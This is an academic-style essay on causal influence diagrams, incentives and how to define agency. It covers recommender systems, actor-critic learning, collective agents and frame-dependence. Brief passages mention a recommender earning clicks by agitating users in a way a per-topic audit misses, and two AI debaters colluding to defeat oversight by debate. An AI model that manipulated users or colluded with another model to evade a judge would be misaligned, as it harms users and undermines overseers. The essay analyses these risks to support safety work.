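The first model has an arrow from X to U, and the second does not. Since X always equals D, utility in both models is 2 when D is 1 and 0 when D is 0.

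An optimal agent chooses D = 1. If we set X to 0, its value when D = 0, while keeping D = 1, utility falls to 1 in the first model and stays at 2 in the second, so only the first has an incentive on X. Everitt and colleagues point out that both diagrams satisfy some earlier definitions of a causal influence diagram, because in each one everything that responds to the decision is downstream of it. Those definitions are therefore too weak for judging incentives.

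As with the mouse, an experiment can settle the matter. Researchers might, for example, show single political posts to calm users and measure how often they click.

### Merging and splitting opinions

Two analysts can also reach different verdicts without either being mistaken about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues say one difficulty with their method is that "it is unclear how to carve up reality" into variables. An analyst might treat users' opinions as one variable or use a separate variable for each topic.

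To compare these choices, we need to define an incentive on several variables at once. Carey extends the single-variable definition to sets by resetting all the variables in a set together to the values they would have had under another decision.

The three toy models below illustrate this definition. In each, the recommender decides whether to show a post (D = 1) or not (D = 0), and A and B are a user's opinions on two topics.

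In the first model, the post agitates users on both topics, and they click if they are agitated on either:

$$A = D, \qquad B = D, \qquad U = \max(A, B).$$

Showing the post is optimal and gives a utility of 1. If we reset A to 0, users are still agitated about B and still click, so there is no incentive on A. By the same reasoning, there is none on B. But if we reset both, utility falls to 0, so there is an incentive on the pair. An auditor who checked one topic at a time would find nothing wrong, even though the recommender gets all its clicks by agitating people.

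In the second model, the post raises both A and B by 1, and utility is the difference between them:

$$A = D, \qquad B = D, \qquad U = A - B.$$

Utility is 0 whatever the recommender does, so every policy is optimal. Suppose it shows the post. Resetting A alone gives −1, and resetting B alone gives 1. Suppose instead that it does not show the post. Giving A alone the value it would have had with the post yields 1, and doing the same for B yields −1. So there is an incentive on each opinion separately. Yet changing both together always leaves utility at 0, so there is none on the pair. (If the definition required the same alternative decision to work for every optimal policy, we could add a small separate bonus for showing the post. Showing it would then be the only optimal choice, and the verdicts would be the same.)

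The verdict on the pair is correct for the posts the recommender has now, since it cannot raise A without raising B. The separate verdicts imply that if someone gave it a new post that raised only A, it would show that post. The second model also has the same form as the cholesterol example, so the total of A and B has no single effect on utility.

In the third model, the post changes A, but only B affects utility, and neither opinion affects the other:

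$$A = D, \qquad U = B.$$

For instance, the post might change the user's taste in music while clicks depend only on their politics. No path runs from the decision to utility through either the user's taste in music or their politics, so the graph rules out an incentive on either.

Suppose the analyst merges A and B into a single variable called "opinions". Under the usual rule, as Englberger and Dhami describe it, the merged variable keeps every arrow into or out of either original. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) similarly draws an arrow between two groups of variables if any member of one directly causes any member of the other. The merged diagram therefore has an arrow from the post to opinions, because of A, and an arrow from opinions to utility, because of B, which together form a path that did not exist before.

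The new path does not create an actual incentive, because resetting the pair changes A but not B, so utility stays the same. But the analyst can no longer use the graph to rule the incentive out. Carey's path test for sets avoids this problem by keeping the variables separate and checking for a path through at least one of them. The third model has no such path.

| Toy model | Incentive on A | Incentive on B | Incentive on the pair | Path through A or B before merging | Path after merging |
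|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click if agitated on either topic | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utility is A minus B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only B affects utility | No | No | No | No | Yes |

After merging, all three models have the same diagram, in which the post affects opinions and opinions affect utility. An analyst cannot tell from that diagram alone whether the recommender has an incentive on opinions, let alone on which ones.

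Merging A and B can also create a loop. If A affects the user's reading habits and those habits affect B, the merged variable both affects reading habits and depends on them. *From Local to Cluster* allows loops between groups of variables, but a causal influence diagram does not, so the analyst could not apply the path test.

### Dropping variables

Dropping variables is safer than merging them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the two as separate operations. An analyst drops a variable by linking its causes directly to its effects. Suppose posts affect mood, mood affects opinions, opinions affect attention, and attention affects clicks. If the analyst drops mood and attention, then in the resulting model posts directly affect opinions, which directly affect clicks.

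*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) describes this replacement of paths with direct arrows and shows that variables can be dropped in any order with the same result. *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs* (2018) notes that the operation does not change which of the remaining variables are upstream of which others.

This guarantees that the path test gives the same verdict, since the verdict depends only on whether the decision is upstream of X and X is upstream of a utility. Dropping other variables cannot change either fact, as long as the analyst keeps these three and does not relabel the decision or the utility. Two analysts who agree about the causal relationships, and about what the recommender decides and is rewarded for, will therefore agree on whether the graph admits an incentive on opinions, even if one includes fifty intermediate steps and the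 other includes none.

Leaving out a variable that affects several others gives them a hidden common cause. The user's original opinions, for example, affect both the posts, through the recommender's model, and the influenced opinions. Leaving out the original opinions therefore conflicts with Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the background factors behind different variables are independent. But the argument that a missing path rules out an incentive does not need this assumption. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, the decision cannot affect utility by way of X, whatever hidden causes there are.

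The actual incentive also stays the same when variables are dropped from the model, provided the agent does not observe them. The definition compares two utilities, and leaving out the steps in between changes neither of them.

The recommender fitted to past clicks is consistent with this result. No path runs from today's posts through today's opinions to today's predicted clicks, whether or not the diagram includes past users. Kenton and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they ask about mechanisms, and in their diagram a single mechanism governs the opinions of both past and present users.

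## Actor-critic learning: one agent or two

In some reinforcement learning systems, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks an action based on those estimates. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor's utility is the critic's score for the action it picks, and the critic's utility depends on how accurately that score predicts the reward. Neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its utility, yet the system as a whole learns to get reward.

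The icy-floor mouse becomes a system of this kind if we split its decision in two. Let Q be the critic's pair of scores for left and right, A the direction the actor picks, S the square where the mouse ends up, and R the reward, which is 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise. The two utilities are

$$Y = Q(A) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W = -(R - Y)^2,$$

where Y belongs to the actor and W to the critic. The critic cannot match a reward of 0 or 1 every time, and the score that does best on average is the probability of finding cheese. With the usual ice and cheese, an accurate critic gives 0.7 to right and 0.3 to left, so the actor goes right.

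### Three diagrams of one system

This system contains two agents under Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, the accurate scores swap and the actor turns left. If the experimenter also holds the critic's scoring rule fixed, the actor keeps going right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. So the critic adapts to the ice, while the actor adapts only to the critic. Terminal arrows link the actor's decision rule to Y and the critic's scoring rule to W. Because no terminal arrow joins the two pairs, the procedure assigns each pair to a separate agent.

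An analyst might think the actor merely follows advice, and so might mark only the critic's scores as a decision. In the resulting diagram, the path from the scores to the critic's utility passes through neither the mouse's position nor the reward. The path test then shows no instrumental control incentive on either, although the system reliably steers towards both. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem with Kenton and colleagues in 2019, as a reason to doubt incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams.

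They answer that the diagram is wrong. It treats the actor's choice as a chance event, but an experiment would show that the actor changes its decision rule in response to the critic's scores. Correcting the diagram doesn't immediately give the right verdict, because Everitt and colleagues defined the incentive for diagrams with a single decision, and the corrected diagram has two. Applying the path test to each agent separately would still show no incentive on position, because no path from either agent's decision to its own utility runs through position. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues extend causal models to several agents but leave incentives in that setting to future work. Kenton and colleagues say that a useful definition would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

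The paper also gives a coarser diagram, which drops Q, Y and W. This leaves the mouse's original diagram, in which the action leads to the position and the position to the reward. The action is now the only decision, and the reward is its utility. The path test applies, and it allows an incentive on both position and reward. With the usual numbers, the incentive is present, as it was for the mouse.

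| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | Incentive on position and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Action and scores | Score of the chosen action; critic's accuracy | Not defined |
| Critic only (mistaken) | Scores | Critic's accuracy | No |
| Coarse single agent | Action | Reward | Yes |

### How omissions change the labels

Reward is a chance variable in the two-agent diagram and a utility in the coarse one. Kenton and colleagues note that when an analyst leaves out a utility but keeps its direct causes, their procedure marks those causes as utilities. Reward is a direct cause of the critic's accuracy, so it becomes a utility when the analyst drops the critic.

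The new label can differ in kind from the old one. The critic's utility does not favour more cheese, because high reward does not make the critic more accurate. The procedure marks reward as a utility because the actor's choice still responds to where the cheese is, even though reward has no further effects in the coarse model.

Similarly, if the analyst leaves out a decision but keeps its direct effects, the procedure marks those effects as decisions. Suppose she drops the mouse's choice and keeps only its position and the cheese. The mouse ends up on the side where the cheese usually is 75% of the time. In this reduced model, its position adapts to the placement of the cheese, so the procedure marks position as a decision.

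Because labels change this easily, getting the expected answer from the coarse actor-critic diagram is not enough reason to accept it. Kenton and colleagues say the diagram is accurate but do not prove it.

### Justifying the coarse diagram

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a proof by extending causal abstraction to models that contain agents. They treat a group as a collective agent if viewing it as a single rational agent successfully predicts its behavior.

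They first define an individual agent. A decision rule counts as an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it meets that standard in every context. A context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. Their main standard is best response, which means choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility while everything else stays fixed. They define utilities as functions of the variables in the graph, without requiring a separate node for each utility. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are logically related, and separate nodes would wrongly suggest that someone could change one utility without changing the other.

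To compare a fine model with a coarse one, an analyst then needs three things:

- A variable alignment gives each coarse variable its own group of fine variables. The groups may not overlap, and some fine variables may belong to none.
- Value maps, written τ, translate the values of each group into a value of the coarse variable.
- Intervention maps, written ω, translate settings of the fine mechanisms into settings of the coarse ones.

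For the actor-critic system, the alignment pairs the action, position and reward with the variables of the same name and omits Q, Y and W. The maps leave all values unchanged.

The coarse model is a mechanised abstraction of the fine one if

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{Sol}(\widetilde{M};\,\tilde{y})}\big(\tau(V)\big) = \mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{Sol}(\widetilde{M}^*;\,\omega(\tilde{y}))}\big(V^*\big)$$

for every intervention ỹ that the maps cover, including no intervention at all. Stars mark the coarse model, V stands for the ordinary variables, and M̃ for the mechanisms. An intervention here changes a rule, such as how slippery the ice is, and the agents then adapt. "Sol" is the set of ways in which all the mechanisms can settle consistently with one another. There may be several, so each side of the equation is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must be the same. The abstraction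 is strong if, in addition, every setting of each coarse mechanism translates at least one setting of the fine mechanisms.

This extends to agents the two-route requirement that Rubenstein and colleagues place on ordinary causal models.

Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 17 states that the single-agent diagram is a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-agent model, and that the coarse actor is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward. The proof is a substitution. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the probabilities that the mouse ends up on the right after choosing left and right, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of cheese in the left and right squares. An accurate critic gives the scores

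$$Q(\text{left}) = s_0 r_1 + (1-s_0)r_0, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = s_1 r_1 + (1-s_1)r_0.$$

The actor picks the direction with the higher score. These scores are the expected rewards, so an agent that maximised reward directly would make the same choice, whatever the ice and the cheese were like. With the usual values of 0.25, 0.75, 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7.

The proof requires the critic to score both directions correctly, which its utility alone does not guarantee. Suppose the critic gives left its correct score of 0.3 but gives right only 0.2. The actor goes left, the critic's score for left is already accurate, and the critic gains nothing by correcting its score for right. Both are choosing best responses, but the mouse misses the 0.7 chance of cheese on the right. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this outcome by building into their equations a critic that scores both actions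 correctly. A critic that learned from experience would need the actor to go right occasionally. If the fine model allowed the bad outcome, it would have a solution that the coarse model lacks, and the equation would not hold.

The coarse model also cannot represent an intervention on the critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it gave left a score of 0.9, the actor would go left, and an analyst who expected it to maximise reward would be wrong. She could also be wrong for a while after the ice changes, because the actor follows the old scores until the critic updates them. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models describe the strategies agents settle on and don't naturally cover learning, during which strategies may cycle. The coarse model therefore supports the claim that the system pursues reward when its critic is intact and has finished learning.

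Both models also assume a division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Commenting on the Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Carey doubts that a physical system comes with such a division, since someone has to say what counts as a policy. Everitt replies that the division follows naturally if the same situation repeats, because a mechanism is then whatever stays in place between rounds while the agent learns.

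### When coarse-graining can create an agent

If dropping a critic from the description can turn reward into a goal, one might worry that a coarse enough description would make anything count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable can be treated as an agent by giving it a constant utility, since every policy is then optimal. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given its direct causes, differs between at least two contexts.

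By their Proposition 16, a coarse variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the fine one. Second, the value maps do not merge different values of the coarse variable's direct causes. Third, every fine mechanism in the variable's group is independent, meaning that it stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are. Rocks that never change size meet the third condition, so describing a wall of them as one dam cannot make it a non-trivial agent if the description meets the other two.

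The condition about merging is needed because merged causes can make a fixed rule look adaptive. In the insurance example from Xia and Bareinboim, the analyst records two plans with very different approval rates as "cheap". If company A adopted company B's mix of plans, the approval rate for cheap plans would fall from 0.74 to 0.26. The rule for approving claims would be the same, but in the coarse model it would seem to respond to what the company sells.

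Proposition 16 does not apply to the actor-critic system, because the actor's decision rule depends on the critic's. The coarse agent gets its ability to adapt from components that already adapt.

In the same discussion on the Alignment Forum, Kenton expects that coarse-graining will not change whether a system contains any agents, though it may change how many. Proposition 16 supports half of this by giving conditions under which coarse-graining cannot create an agent in a system that had none. But coarse-graining can remove agents. If an analyst drops the mouse's choice and records only whether the mouse has left the middle square, which it always has, she finds no agent.

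### Two agents with the same goal

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn about only by watching. Because the robot and the human have the same utility, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, which arises because the example breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it in later work.

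Jørgensen and colleagues give a case in which a shared goal is not enough to make two agents a collective agent of this kind. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Both get a utility of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. If both choose 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they can stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The fine, two-agent model therefore has two solutions and the coarse, single-agent model has one, so the equation fails.

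The verdict changes if the agents reason differently. If each agent assumes that the other will respond to its choice, both pick 1, and the single-agent model becomes a strong mechanised abstraction. An analyst who knows only the agents' goals therefore cannot tell whether they will act as a single agent.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence using a different test. It measures synergy, the information that a group's joint behaviour carries beyond what its members carry separately. Prompting the models to reason about one another moved their interactions from disorder towards stable coordination on a shared goal. However, a group could have high synergy without maximising anything, so this measure does not identify a collective goal the way a mechanised abstraction does.

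### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also test how well whole countries can stand in for their voters. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen i of country c has the utility

$$a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the total. The interventions lower a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

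In the coarse model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, using A, B and D in place of a, b and d. A country that maximises this utility pollutes by

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q.$$

Only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the interventions change only A/B. For the first two voting rules below, they estimate D/B from how a country responds when the interventions affect only other countries' citizens. They then train a neural network to predict A/B from the interventions on all 1,000 citizens. They compare the resulting predictions with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels that occur without intervention.

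The simulation covers three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for. Under a random dictator, one randomly drawn citizen in each country chooses the level. The errors in the table are mean absolute errors on 500 new interventions, added up over the five countries.

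| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

VCG serves as a check on the method. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility, so the coarse model is exact, and the remaining error comes from training the network. Under median voting, the coarse model isn't guaranteed to be exact. If the same citizen were always the median, the country would act on that citizen's utility, but an intervention can change which citizen is the median.

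Under a random dictator, each country acts in any single draw as an agent with its dictator's utility. But the dictator changes between draws, and no one can tell from the interventions who will be drawn. Jørgensen and colleagues gave the model the average citizen's D/B in this case to improve its chances, yet it still did worse than the baseline.

The low errors for VCG and median voting are weaker evidence of collective agency than they may seem. Once the D/B ratios are fixed, any five pollution levels can be the countries' best responses to one another, if we set

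$$\frac{A_c}{B_c} = 2\left(q_c + \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q\right)$$

for each country. The network can choose these ratios afresh for every intervention, using information about every citizen in every country. A flexible enough network could therefore fit countries that set their pollution by any fixed formula, whether or not they were pursuing anything. So the simulation mainly shows that an analyst can predict the outcome from the interventions under two of the voting rules and not under the third. A harder test would let each country's ratios depend only on its own citizens, and check whether the country then responds to the others' pollution as its utility predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation only as a proof of concept.

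### What a behavioural test leaves out

Even a harder test would look only at what a group does. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues against treating organised groups as black boxes and holds that the main evidence for what a group intends should be the beliefs and intentions of the members who take part in its internal processes. If two companies always made the same decisions, one through open discussion and the other because one manager manipulated every vote, a behavioural test would attribute the same goal to both. Corver would want to know what the people inside each company intended before saying what the company did.

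*Five elements of group agency* (2025) also sets out conditions that go beyond such behaviour. A group agent must act flexibly as its goals require, and its members must intentionally go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, which enables the group to make and honour commitments. A country that uses VCG can satisfy Jørgensen and colleagues' equation exactly even if no one speaks for it and it never makes a promise.

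Jørgensen and colleagues mention another account, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, which requires a group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. In the actor-critic system, the critic's scores are the obvious candidate for a representation. The coarse diagram leaves them out, so anyone who accepts List and Pettit's account would need the finer diagram to decide whether the system is an agent.

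The difference could matter in AI oversight by debate, one of the uses that Jørgensen and colleagues suggest for their framework. Two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and the method may fail if they collude. Proposition 16 could rule out a collective agent if both debaters' decision rules were fixed, but not if each adapts to the other. A behavioural test might show that two adaptive debaters act like one agent, but it would not show whether they had coordinated deliberately or whether training had separately pushed each towards the same goal. Developers would need to know which of these had happened to fix the problem.

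## Thermostats and trained policies: where the agent's boundary lies

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room is below 20°C and turns it off when the room is warmer. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat now turns on the cooler when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change in what its actions do. But its designers would have given it a different rule if they had known about the cooler. The combined system of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

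"Discovering Agents" reaches a similar verdict about reinforcement learning, where engineers usually freeze a policy after training. Suppose the icy-floor mouse is a program that has learned to go right, and the ice then changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The frozen policy keeps going right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. Retraining on the new ice would produce a policy that goes left and succeeds 70% of the time. The paper therefore counts the training process as an agent, but not the frozen policy, which doesn't adapt to the change.

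These verdicts don't conflict, because a policy and the process that trains it are different systems. Kenton and colleagues think that an analyst looking for goal-directed behaviour often needs to consider the wider system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The verdict about the wider system explains why the mouse goes right, but it is a poor guide to what the mouse will do when the ice changes and nobody retrains it.

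### Frozen networks that adapt in context

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but its output also depends on its context, which can include instructions, earlier actions and their results. The model can therefore change its behaviour in response to experience while its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the map from input to output as fixed, with only the conditions fed into it varying.

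Whether such a model passes the test for agency depends on which of these counts as its decision rule. Suppose a frozen program controls the mouse and receives a record of all earlier trials. It tries each move fifty times and then makes whichever move has led to cheese more often. It settles on going right with the usual ice, but on going left if an experimenter changes the ice for every trial.

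One experimenter studies a single late trial and treats the earlier ones as learning. She sees that the program's rule for that trial changes with the ice, and concludes that the program is an agent. Another experimenter treats all the trials as one long episode. He takes the rule to be the program's map from records to moves, which is the same whatever the ice is like, so he concludes that the program is not an agent.

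The test, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, supports the first experimenter's view, because the mouse in their example also learns from earlier trials and does not have to store what it learns in its weights. Their verdict on frozen policies also allows exceptions, because they say only that such policies are not agents "in general".

Two papers on AI agents disagree in a similar way. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave a frozen model an external memory, where it stored lessons from feedback on its work. One model, Mistral Large, succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single attempt as it did with a fixed store of documents. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls this kind of agent a "frozen novice" because its weights are the same in every session. It accepts that the model and its memory together may improve a great deal, but points out that the model is no more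 competent than before without the stored notes. The two papers can agree about the result of any experiment and still disagree about whether the notes are part of the agent.

*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) draws a boundary inside the system, between an inner and an outer policy. The inner policy is a frozen model. The outer policy learns from reward which of 729 configurations of prompts, tools, memory and other settings to give the model. The system as a whole can therefore adapt even though the model's weights stay fixed.

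Where a system stores its experience can also affect what it does. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that adding weight updates to in-context learning raised average performance when the updates used a method called GRPO. On a software engineering benchmark, a second method, SDPO, left fewer attempts unfinished but led to more wrong submissions and a lower success rate. An analyst who did not distinguish context from weights would miss effects like these.

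However, improving with feedback isn't enough to pass the test for agency, because a system could improve by memorising correct answers. To apply the test, an experimenter would have to change what the system's actions do, for instance by swapping the effects of two commands across many tasks, and see whether the system learned to switch which command it used.

### Four choices behind a verdict

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that whether a system counts as an agent is relative to a frame. It adapts four conditions for agency from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. The paper argues that each condition requires a choice by the analyst, so agency depends on those choices.

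To illustrate the boundary problem, the paper cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick could be part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing, so more than one boundary can be reasonable. But two analysts who draw different boundaries are asking about different systems, as with the thermostat and its designers, so they need not disagree. The paper anticipates this reply and says its argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

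The second condition excludes things like a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, because the source of the movement is outside the wall. Here the paper relies on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables can determine which of them count as decisions. But some choices of variables are worse than others, as the model of the mouse without the cheese showed.

The third condition is the hardest to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. The paper suggests that a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. It concludes that an analyst needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. That seems right, but there is an obvious reason to rule out trivial goals. A constant utility, such as a reward of zero for every outcome, fits all behaviour and so predicts nothing. Other far-fetched goals can fail a test. The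 paper says that a broken thermostat with a constant output could be understood as aiming for 20°C. If it had that aim, it should heat for longer when someone opens a window, and it doesn't.

The argument is strongest for adaptation, which depends on what counts as a change. The two experimenters who disagreed about the mouse program both accurately describe everything it does.

The paper also calls the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that verdicts depend on them. A choice is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to prefer one option to another, and the paper doesn't show this. It leaves open how to choose a frame but suggests that predictive or explanatory power might be a basis, which would make some frames better than others.

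The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. Its individual claims are also weaker than its conclusion. It says that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, and that the choice of variables changes the verdict in some cases. Neither claim rules out systems that get the same verdict under every reasonable frame.

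### A boundary that changes the optimal policy

The paper's claim about boundaries draws on *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019), which gives mathematical examples. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. An analyst can treat this step as part of the agent or as part of its environment. The program runs the same way either way, but the optimal policy may differ depending on that choice.

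The following game is a small version of one of Jiang's examples. The player moves carefully or carelessly, and the screen then shows one of two pictures, A or B. Pressing the button that matches the picture earns a reward of 1, and pressing the other button earns nothing. Picture A appears with probability 0.9 after a careful move and 0.6 after a careless one. The two pictures look identical after the program shrinks them.

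| Where the shrinking step belongs | What the agent receives | Best reward after a careful move | Best reward after a careless move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Shrunken image | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent | Full image | 1 | 1 |

If shrinking the image is part of the environment, the agent can't tell the pictures apart, and its best policy is to move carefully and press button A. If shrinking is part of the agent, the environment supplies the full image, and the optimal policy for full images is to press whichever button matches. That policy always wins, so moving carefully would not improve it. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether an optimal agent would try to make picture A more likely.

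But a program that always shrinks its images cannot follow the second policy. Jiang notes that a fixed policy has the same expected return from the start of the game wherever the boundary lies. If the program moves carefully and presses A, it earns 0.9 on average under either description. The boundary only changes which other policies the analyst compares this one with. To predict what training will produce, she should leave out policies the program can't carry out. If engineers might remove the shrinking step, she has reason to consider the second boundary too.

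Choosing the wrong boundary can prevent learning. Jiang shows that a learner may gain nothing from watching an optimal player who sees more than it does. In this game, such a player might move carelessly, press A sometimes and B at other times, and win every time. A learner that sees only shrunken images could not work out why the player chose each button, or that it should move carefully itself.

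At one extreme, an analyst can put the outcomes of all future random events into the environment's starting state. If the icy-floor mouse could see in advance whether it would slip, it could always reach the right-hand square, and would find the cheese with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7. If it could also see where the cheese would be, it would always find the cheese. An analyst can learn little from the optimal policies for these boundaries about a mouse that can't see the future.

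Better mathematics can sometimes remove the dependence on the boundary. In another of Jiang's examples, the learner has only one action, with an expected reward of 0.5. A standard analysis guarantees a reward of at least 0.5 under one boundary but only −0.5 under another. Jiang's new analysis guarantees 0.5 under both because its assumptions don't refer to the boundary.

### Objectivity and stated frames

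Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to making agency depend on an observer's frame. They argue that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of the system. They propose looking instead at how the system processes information.

They distinguish three classes of system. A Class I system responds directly to its input and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but processes information by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own output:

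$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t).$$

Here I is the input, R the output, 𝒯 the current rule, 𝒢 the way the rule changes, and ε random noise. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not every Class III system is one.

They illustrate the classes by simulating a thermostatic switch, an electrical component with a memory, and a version of that component that also adjusts its own sensitivity. When the input repeatedly changed sign, the switch responded at once, the second device responded after a constant delay, and the third responded after a delay that grew steadily. Anyone who repeated the simulation could measure these differences.

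But sorting systems into the classes also requires a frame. Suppose a device multiplies its input by a number called its gain, then raises the gain by a tenth of the output. If the gain starts at 1 and the input is always 1, the outputs are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. An analyst who treats "multiply by the current gain" as the rule will see the rule change and put the device in Class III. Another could treat the gain as a memory that a fixed rule uses and updates, and put the device in Class II. The two analysts agree about every output. They could disagree in the same way about a frozen network and its context.

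In the simulation, the variables that adjust sensitivity change more slowly than the device's memory. One could use this physical difference to separate changing rules from changing memories, but would still have to decide how slowly a variable must change to count as part of the rules. Kagan and colleagues also warn that measuring over too long a window can average out the signs of adaptation.

Even their verdict on thermostats depends on the description. They put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, where the input should be recoverable from the output apart from noise. But we can't tell from "heater on" whether the room is at 10°C or 15°C. The thermostat meets this condition only if the analyst describes its input as "too cold" or "warm enough".

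A property can depend on a frame and still be objective once the frame is stated. A train passenger may be at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true regardless of how anyone looks at her. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes a related point in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", arguing that a pattern exists in data if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found it. Two observers can choose to use different patterns in the same data and accept different rates of error, but the patterns exist independently of their choice.

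*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a way to check whether a physical system can be interpreted as solving a particular POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the state of the world directly and has to rely on its beliefs about it. Given a model of the system, an analyst checks whether its internal states change as beliefs should and whether its outputs are optimal given those beliefs. The verdict depends on which POMDP she chose, but anyone who checks the same model against the same POMDP should reach the same verdict.

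Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, also combines a choice of description with a physical fact. A physicist studying a gas treats both a hand that compresses it and a wind that pushes it down a mountain as external agents because she ignores what made them move. But Rovelli derives a physical limit on choice. Choosing among N alternatives creates log₂N bits of information, which requires a corresponding increase in entropy. In his model, a system at the same temperature as its surroundings therefore cannot choose. The model does not address goals, however, since its "agent" is a warm body that passes heat at random to one of N cooler parts of the world.

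These replies may not fully satisfy Kagan and colleagues, who want a test for agency partly because agency may matter to moral status. How people ought to treat a system presumably shouldn't depend on how they choose to describe it. If reasonable frames lead to different verdicts, whether the system is an agent has no single answer unless a frame is specified.

### Agents and devices

In Dennett's terms, we take the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We take the physical stance when we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Newton's laws easily predict the curve of a falling stone. Saying that the stone wanted to reach the ground would not explain why it took that path.

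Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less well. They then compare how probable the observed behaviour is under each description. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

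$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over possible devices.

They test the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, its next move can depend only on its last move and the square in front of it. If it is described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability under each description, so the description with the lower number fits better.

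| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |
| Changes target, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changes target, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

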